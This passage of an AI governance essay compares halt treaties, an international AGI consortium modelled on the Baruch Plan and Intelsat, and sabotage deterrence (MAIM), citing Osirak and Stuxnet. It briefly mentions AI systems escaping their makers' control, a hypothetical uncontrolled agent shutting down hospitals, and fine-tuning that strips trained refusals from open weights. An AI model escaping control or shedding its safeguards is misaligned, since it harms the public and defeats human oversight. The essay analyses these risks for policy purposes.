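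This shift would be worse than the one in 1922. Cruisers were a cheaper and weaker substitute for battleships, so competition in cruisers did less harm than the race it replaced. A better algorithm can produce the model the cap was meant to prevent, and it spreads far faster than a navy could build ships.

The drafters' answer is the ban on research, which has no equivalent in the naval treaty. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that a few hundred do most of the crucial work. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft cites American law, which since 1946 has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. It also cites a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs.

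The ban might slow research considerably, since most researchers want to work legally and depend on colleagues and published papers. But it is the hardest part of the treaty to check. Developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such work might escape notice. A government could also run it as a secret military project. Barnett points out that interviewing people becomes much less useful if AI systems can do the research themselves. The treaty would still provide extra time, but how much depends on the rate of progress, which current estimates put anywhere between 3 and 60.

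### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, including possible cures for diseases. The United States would give up its lead, investors and companies would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers over researchers and data centres. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a ten per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at ten per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand will find the treaty's sacrifices absurd.

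Barnett argues against waiting for clearer signs of danger, because some steps cannot be undone. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Nor can anyone make people forget a better algorithm after it has been published. This is a good reason to act before the danger is obvious, but it doesn't establish how early to act, and it would have supported a halt at almost any point in the past decade. Barnett's own recommendation is more modest. He wants governments to take relatively cheap steps now so that a halt remains possible if they decide they need one.

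Another objection is that AI itself could solve the alignment problem, so a short pause would be enough. OpenAI once had a team devoted to using AI this way, and Anthropic still pursues the idea. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGI systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They allow that the plan could work, but argue that nobody should risk everyone's life on it.

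The treaty could also help dictators, because it would put AI chips in a few guarded places and give governments lists of scientists to watch. The drafters reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give unrivalled power to one to ten people. But they also think nobody is on course to make superintelligence controllable, so their reply depends on an outcome they consider unlikely. Their stronger answer is to limit the powers the treaty would create, for example through narrow legal authority and control by several countries.

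### Slowing down instead of stopping

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed milder measures in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

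The essay's plan has one advantage over MIRI's draft, which is that companies can begin without a treaty. An evaluator based at Anthropic could see a dangerous result months before the public did. But the companies would still be building more capable systems, and an evaluator in San Francisco cannot reassure the Chinese government unless it trusts him. Companies that make voluntary promises also face the competitive pressure that Brundage described.

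Neither approach has much support from governments. Scher and colleagues concede that the US and Chinese governments lack the political will for a halt. Trump's opposition to rules on AI also makes a treaty to slow its development unlikely. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres. That would slow the growth of American computing power, but companies could still train models on their existing chips, and China could keep building data centres.

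Supporters of a halt have had more success with the public. Tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft argues that political will often appears suddenly, for example after an alarming accident. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline within a year, but that took only cables and teleprinters, whereas a halt needs chip registers, trained inspectors and sensors that governments do not yet have.

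A company can slow AI development on trust, but a government that slows its companies will want proof that its rival is doing the same. Barnett argues that a slowdown would need largely the same verification system as a halt. Governments that disagree about whether to halt could therefore still agree to start counting chips. Each year they wait, there are more chips to find, and better algorithms reduce the number a secret project would need.

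## The Baruch Plan and proposals for an international AI authority

MIRI's treaty would stop every country from building superintelligence. Other writers would let one international body build advanced AI on behalf of all its members, so that no country could use it to dominate the rest. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They consider it a rare moment because influential Americans seriously thought about giving up their country's monopoly on a new weapon.

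### A plan to own the world's uranium

In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the United Nations should have a commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position, and it asked five consultants to draft a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned electricity producer, chaired the group, and its best-known member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946.

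The consultants did not think inspections alone could stop countries from building bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what its owners intended. The report therefore proposed giving all dangerous work to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and every plant that could make bomb material. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the plan, the authority would also do research on weapons so that its staff could recognise new threats. Countries could still run power stations, on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Fuel can't be made useless for bombs in this way, though many people at the time believed it could.

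International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. If the authority alone could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a history written for the US Congress, the consultants saw this as one of the plan's great advantages. In the terms Vaynman and Volpe use for AI, inspectors would have had to distinguish the authority's plants from all others, which was easy, instead of civilian plants from military ones, which was hardly possible.

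The report also proposed that the authority spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would gain a decisive advantage.

Acheson's committee then insisted on a section about carrying out the plan in stages. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army. If the Americans gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviets would be stronger. The consultants disliked specifying the order of steps because it implied that they distrusted other countries, but they gave in. Under the final version, the United States would hand over its bombs last, and the report set no date for the country to stop making more.

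### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Baruch's best-known change was that any country that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable. He let private companies keep the mines. Most of his advisers were bankers, and mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership.

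The dispute over the veto lasted throughout the negotiations, though it probably had little practical importance. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction was war, and the other countries could go to war without a Security Council vote. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made this point at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had told the American public so often how much the veto mattered that he could no longer compromise on it.

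### Gromyko's reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order of Baruch's plan. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. A committee would work out afterwards how to check compliance. At the time, only the United States had any bombs to destroy.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
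|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of uranium mines | The authority | Companies or countries, under the authority's control | Countries |
| First step | A survey of raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over last | Given up once the authority was working | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Left open; the plan would mainly give warning of cheating | Swift, with no veto | Each country punishes its own violators; the veto stays |

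In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The Soviet Union later accepted periodic inspections of declared sites, but it would not let inspectors live in the country and offered almost nothing on secret plants. A committee of scientists reported in October that it knew of no technical reason why control should be impossible. At the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to Wu. The vote did not resolve the dispute, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 warheads.

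### Why it failed

Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, explained to Truman in July 1946 that, in the Soviet view, the Soviet Union had only "two cards which she can use in negotiating with us": the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch wanted a survey to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have left after the survey having lost almost nothing.

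The survey would also have been useful to anyone planning an attack. American officers in the late 1940s had great difficulty choosing targets because they did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. Several generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and the public did not want another war. Even so, a Soviet planner would have had reason to worry that inspectors would draw up a target list.

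Better stages would not have solved this problem. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its survival. Letting foreigners travel freely could also have weakened Stalin's control at home. The Soviet Union was unusually secretive to begin with, but Vaynman and Volpe expect the same "dead zone" for AI.

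Stalin committed himself fully to building a bomb after August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have. Spies inside the American project, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, sped up the Soviet programme by passing on information. Espionage also damaged trust, because news of a Soviet spy ring broke early in 1946, just as the Americans were drafting their plan. Historians disagree about how much the news affected American policy.

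American leaders were not very committed either. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many officials expected to keep the monopoly for years, so they saw little reason to trade it for a promise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, an estimate that proved much closer.

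Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved it. They can imagine it succeeding only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. Stalin's ambition looks like the hardest obstacle to remove, because a fairer order of steps would have answered his best objection without changing his mind about the bomb. This judgement is uncertain because historians have had much less Soviet material than American.

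The order of steps in the Baruch Plan matters more for AI than Stalin's role does, because any two countries of unequal strength will have trouble agreeing who disarms first. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That is part of the explanation, but the Soviet Union also objected that the plan would preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons AI writers have drawn from the nuclear case, cites a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues that focuses on this objection. They argue that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

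### Designs for an AI authority

The AI proposal closest to the Acheson–Lilienthal report is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still make narrow AI products. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drafts its own moratorium, calls the consortium proposal promising.

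The consortium would have to own or control the largest training computers, since its members would forbid anyone else to use them for that purpose. The members would support it collectively and share the benefits equitably, but they would still have to negotiate what "equitably" means, which would be the hardest part of the bargaining. If the consortium earned a trillion dollars, dividing the money by population would give India about as much as China, while dividing it by contribution would give most of it to the United States. Members would also have to agree on how to allocate votes, because one vote per country would let dozens of small states outvote the two that had given up their own programmes.

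*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, draws on the example of a body that settled these questions. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members received votes and earnings in proportion to the money they invested. At the start, an American company, Comsat, held 61 per cent, western European countries held 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5 per cent between them.

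Important decisions needed at least 73.5 per cent of the votes, a threshold set 12.5 percentage points above the share of the largest member, the United States. The United States could therefore block any such decision, but even with Canada, Japan and Australia it had only 69.5 per cent, so it always needed some European votes to pass one. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, shares followed each member's use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes.

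An AGI project like this would benefit American allies, because they would own part of the computers and have some influence over decisions, which they lack when American companies build AGI alone. The United States would keep most of the control at first and get help paying for the project. Poor countries would benefit less, because they could buy services but only a small share of the company.

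The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and started its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. That did little harm, since two satellite networks can exist side by side. But if China responded to a Western AGI project by building its own, the Western project would have reduced the number of competitors without ending the race.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most prominent people to warn about AI, has called for a "humanity defense organization". He would prefer several non-profit laboratories in different democracies to a single one, so that nobody could seize the most capable AI by taking over one laboratory. The "strategic balance" of 1946 had a similar purpose.

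### Handing over the computers

The consortium is the most ambitious of these designs, and it would require the United States and China to pool their programmes. They would meet the problem of 1946 at every step:

1. Both countries declare their chips and data centres. American companies already announce many of theirs, so the United States would reveal little. China would have to reveal its smuggled Nvidia chips and how many chips Huawei really makes. Washington could then use the list to close the smuggling routes and walk out, which is Baruch's survey with chips in place of uranium.
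2. Both stop training large models outside the consortium. The country that is behind stays behind, while the leader goes on using its better models.
3. Both hand over their chips in instalments.
4. Both hand over the weights of their best models and the methods they used to train them.
5. The consortium trains a joint model and distributes the gains.

The third step shows what the consultants' "strategic balance" would mean for AI. Suppose the United States has 80 of every 100 advanced chips and China has 20. In each of four rounds, both countries hand a quarter of their original stock to the consortium, which places half of those chips in each country. If the consortium collapses, each government seizes the chips on its soil.

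| Rounds completed | American chips after a collapse | Chinese chips after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 65 | 35 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 |

Small instalments limit the United States' risk to 7.5 chips in each round before it sees whether China has kept its word. But the risk adds up, and by the end a collapse would leave the United States with no lead and China with more than twice the chips it started with. A Chinese government that had never intended to stay in the agreement would do best by cooperating until the fourth round.

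The consortium could instead put 80 per cent of its chips in the United States. A collapse would return both countries to where they began, which would suit the United States. China, however, would have given up its own programme to join a laboratory most of which the United States could take back at any time. Any division in between makes a collapse less attractive to one side and more attractive to the other. The two governments could ignore this problem only if both thought a collapse very unlikely, and then they would have little need for the balance.

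The fourth step is the worst because knowledge, unlike chips, can't be returned. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to limit what people could reveal about it. He wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviets. Model weights would be even more useful to a rival, because anyone with enough chips can run them immediately. The leader would therefore want to share its weights last, but without them the consortium would have to spend months or years rebuilding what American companies already have.

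One solution would be for both countries to load their model weights at the same time into a data centre from which neither could copy them. This would require chips secure enough to withstand both countries' intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues found that security at that level was still an unsolved problem in 2025.

### What the United Nations and China have set up

No existing body resembles any of these designs. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on international law, finds no political will to create anything as elaborate as the IAEA. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported such an agency in 2023, but the Global Digital Compact that member states adopted the next year did not mention one.

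The General Assembly created two less ambitious bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research on AI's benefits and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate change. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others can discuss the findings. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can give orders to countries or companies, and their mandates exclude military AI.

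The Security Council can give orders, at least in theory. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. According to Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating*, Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common tests of AI models, ways for countries to verify each other's promises, and a system for reporting serious incidents.

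Altman said that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its views on everyone else. Bengio told the council that AI companies had chosen to race and could choose to stop, according to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Delangue was more worried about powerful AI being limited to a few companies and countries, and he recommended open-source models as a remedy, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Open-source models are hard to combine with a consortium that keeps its weights secret. The council's members disagreed about what to do. Even if they agreed on an AI authority, the United States and China could each veto the council's decisions, which would revive Baruch's argument about the veto.

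The day before the briefing, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He said that the country was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier. The administration objects to international bodies with power over American AI, but Trump still agreed to bilateral talks with Xi the same week as his speech.

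China has taken the opposite position. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promises to uphold the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023.

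Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa among the members, but not the United States or any member of the European Union. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are among the five countries that Washington singled out in its November rule on chip exports. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. The courses would benefit a country with few engineers, but the offer doesn't include a share of anyone's computers or a vote on what Chinese companies build.

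In 1946 the United States, which led in nuclear technology, offered to create an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. With AI, the roles are reversed: China, which is behind, has created an organisation, and the United States, which leads, rejects such bodies. The suspicion is similar, however. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation predicted that any control organisation would in reality be American, and officials in Washington can easily think that one with its headquarters in Shanghai would in reality be Chinese.

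### Firms, chips and the missing Hiroshima

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs, the plants and the secrets, so it could offer to hand them over. Private companies now own most of the leading models and data centres. The government would have to buy them, seize them or force their owners to join, and any of these would lead to years of lawsuits and lobbying. Even in 1946, mining companies got international ownership of mines removed from the plan, though the plan hardly affected their profits. *Silicon Sovereigns* says that international organisations are often unsuited to giving private companies a direct role, and sometimes strongly oppose it. If so, the people who know most about the technology might have no seat in an international AI authority.

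Uranium was less scarce than the Americans believed, though writers on AI often cite it as the kind of single scarce ingredient that AI lacks. Wu notes that prospectors later found it in places nobody had expected in 1946, so an authority that owned the known mines would have had to keep acquiring new ones. Advanced chips are in some ways easier to control, because they have to be manufactured and only a few factories make them. The harder problem is that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a secret project needs, whereas a bomb always needs several kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

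Sharing the gains would be difficult for a related reason. The consultants planned to give countries denatured fuel, and an AI authority would similarly want to give its members models that could cure diseases but not design weapons. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can often undo this with a little more training. The authority would therefore probably have to keep the weights and let members use its models remotely. Members would then depend on the authority much more than a country with its own fuel and power station would have.

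Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. A few hidden warheads would have mattered less to a country that already had that ability. Nobody has identified a similar limit for AI, so a government would have more to fear from a member that cheated a little.

AI has also had no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima, which came at the end of a terrible war and made proposals respectable that would normally have seemed naive. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed specialists but killed nobody. Even the fear that followed Hiroshima did not produce an international authority, so it is a weak precedent for people who hope that warnings alone will produce one for AI.

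Hiroshima also made the bomb more attractive, because it showed that the weapon worked. American officials called it "the winning weapon", and Stalin sped up his own programme. An AI accident, such as an agent that nobody controlled shutting down hospitals in several countries, could frighten governments without giving any of them a reason to want such an agent. A successful AI attack by one country on another would be much more like Hiroshima, and the attacker would be the country least willing to hand its system over to an international authority.

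## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A treaty or an international authority needs rival governments to agree. Some writers think rivals could hold each other back without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

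MAIM is partly a forecast that powerful states will threaten to sabotage rival AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. It is also advice to make those threats predictable and to keep AI projects open to attack, so that nobody dares to try for dominance.

### Why states would turn to sabotage

The only country with superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals could die along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival would have reason to stop the project in either case. Promises would not reassure the rival, because of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

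Proponents of these threats most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Thousands of such systems working day and night might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

A state that feared this would have several options, from the mildest to the most violent:

1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by spoiling its training.
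3. Attack its computers or power supply openly over a network.
4. Strike its data centres with missiles or other conventional weapons.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance and say what conduct would lead to each. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and later adding inspections, so that governments would rely less on spies. They also advise against protecting AI projects too heavily, because a rival that could no longer use a cyberattack might use a missile.

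The advice on protection is hard to follow because *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that companies keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Their security would have to stop a criminal gang while still being weak enough for the Chinese state to get in. Other researchers reject deliberately weak security. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI systems more resilient, and Mazarr prefers mutual restraint to threats.

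TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which restates the case for general readers, presents MAIM as a way to maintain strategic advantage as well as prevent escalation. These aims conflict for the leading country. If the United States and China can each sabotage the other's best project, the United States has given up part of its lead.

### Retaliation and prevention

Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it attacks a rival's AI project before anyone has used the project for harm. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, though in Fearon's terms it is prevention, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

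*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting it. Attacking is better than waiting when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success makes sense for any prize worth more than about 12. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth more than 910. Missile submarines are so hard to find that they push π towards zero, where no prize is large enough to justify a strike and both sides can wait.

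According to the same paper, waiting is dangerous in the race to AGI because the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. Staying out of the race also doesn't protect the loser if the winner loses control of its system. Under MAIM, the rival therefore makes its threat earlier, while it can still do some damage. But it must then act on a guess about what the project will become.

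*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, compared the two kinds of deterrence on seven points. Both men worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank.

| Condition | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | The launch of nuclear weapons | No single event; progress is gradual |
| Warning | States can see missiles coming | Much of the work may be invisible |
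| Knowing who is responsible | Usually easy | Often hard |
| Ability to respond | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unclear against advanced AI |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Perhaps only a delay |
| Control of the technology | Weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape its makers' control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Little so far |

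Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test. A saboteur does not need to survive a first strike, because it acts before there is one. The victim does not need to know who sabotaged its project either, since the risk of losing the project can deter it anyway. Two rows in the table therefore no longer matter, but the others still do. For MAIM to work, a state must recognise a dangerous project and be able to stop it in time. It must also expect to lose less from the victim's retaliation than from doing nothing. Its rival must know all this before deciding whether to race.

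### Recognising a dangerous project

Observers can count chips and photograph data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much and is harder to detect. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and think it was racing to build superintelligence, or they might miss a better design that needed few chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them.

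Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that in any three-month period there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has started a recursion. Its opponent's spies detect 90 per cent of real cases, but also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of the periods when nothing has happened. An alarm would then be correct only

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent

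of the time. A government that attacked at every alarm would hit a harmless project about twice in every three attacks. If it waited for better evidence, it would make fewer such mistakes but might act too late.

According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a recursion is also a poor threshold because companies approach it gradually. Each new model takes over a little more of the research, so a government could always claim that its latest step was too small to justify an attack. By the time AI systems did all of the research, there might be only days or weeks left to act. Foreign spies would find each step even harder to judge than the developers do.

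Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But everyone would know if the American power grid had failed, and would be unsure only about how Washington would respond, whereas a rival may not know whether a recursion has started.

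Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish conduct that it needs the inspections to detect. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to respond to something outsiders can already see, such as a very large concentration of chips. MIRI recommends an earlier threshold of this kind, although it would delay some of AI's benefits. The arrangement would resemble the treaty MIRI proposes, with sabotage as the penalty.

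### Stopping it in time

Leading AI projects need buildings full of expensive chips, which give off so much heat that the buildings are hard to hide underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They conclude that a major power could seriously disrupt any current project.

Disrupting a project is easier than ending it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after most kinds of interference they could continue from an earlier copy. They could also rebuild a damaged data centre or move the work to another. The essay from MIRI mentions two war games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. According to the essay, sabotage had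 not stopped AI development in any game its writer had seen, though the sample was small.

The likely effect on a determined government depends on how much it wants superintelligence. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of the project and s the chance that sabotage ends it for good. Trying is worthwhile as long as

(1 − s)V > I

If the prize is worth ten times the cost of the project, sabotage has to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. If the prize is worth a hundred times the cost, sabotage has to succeed at least 99 per cent of the time. Suppose sabotage succeeds only half the time, and the saboteur adds a further punishment whenever it does. With the larger prize, that punishment would have to inflict a loss of more than 98 times the project's cost, which is nearly the value of the prize. Few punishments short of war are that severe. MIRI similarly expects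 MAIM to drift from attacks on AI projects towards attacks on everything else.

The calculation assigns no value to restraint. A government that could expect a safe and prosperous future without superintelligence would be easier to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND still see a problem, because a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, and so has little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could be useful even if the government goes ahead. They would make it spend money on protection instead of research, and might steer it away from a recursion towards slower methods that rivals find less frightening.

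However, protecting AI projects from sabotage also creates a danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally favours deterrence over racing, but warns that projects may become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. That would leave missile strikes as the only threat, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. MAIM may therefore work best early on, when projects are easy to disrupt, although few governments are worried enough at that stage to do it.

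### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

The raid ended that possibility, because France never rebuilt the reactor. But the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that Osirak had been poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made cheating difficult. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, went further in 2011 after interviewing Iraqi scientists and studying their accounts. She concluded that before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm decision or a well-organised programme. A few months after the raid, Saddam Hussein's government released the physicist Jafar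 Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium.

Inspectors discovered this programme after the Gulf War. By one often repeated estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 in the decade after the raid. It had still not produced a bomb by 1991, when war and then inspections ended it.

Nobody can say how much time Israel gained. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had to start again with a harder method and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that without the raid Iraq might have moved more slowly, with foreigners watching. The raid probably delayed a plutonium bomb, but it also gave Saddam more reason to want a bomb and led his engineers to hide their work.

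Israel had a better result in September 2007, when it bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria did not rebuild it. A strike seems more likely to succeed when a programme depends on one site and on foreign help. China's AI companies depend on foreign chips, so the loss of a large data centre could set them back for some time. American companies have many data centres and priority access to new chips, and their engineers would keep their knowledge after an attack.

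### Stuxnet and the centrifuges

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings, so for months the failures looked like poor engineering. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010, and journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

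Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group. That was about 11 per cent of the centrifuges the worm could have damaged. MIRI uses this figure to argue that an attack on AI hardware would also miss most of its targets.

Estimates of the delay differ widely. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka compared such claims with the inspectors' records and found little sign of a lasting setback. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attacks, and discovering the worm helped its engineers find weaknesses in their systems. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, writing the same year, also judged the physical effects modest and stressed how much intelligence and preparation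 the operation had required.

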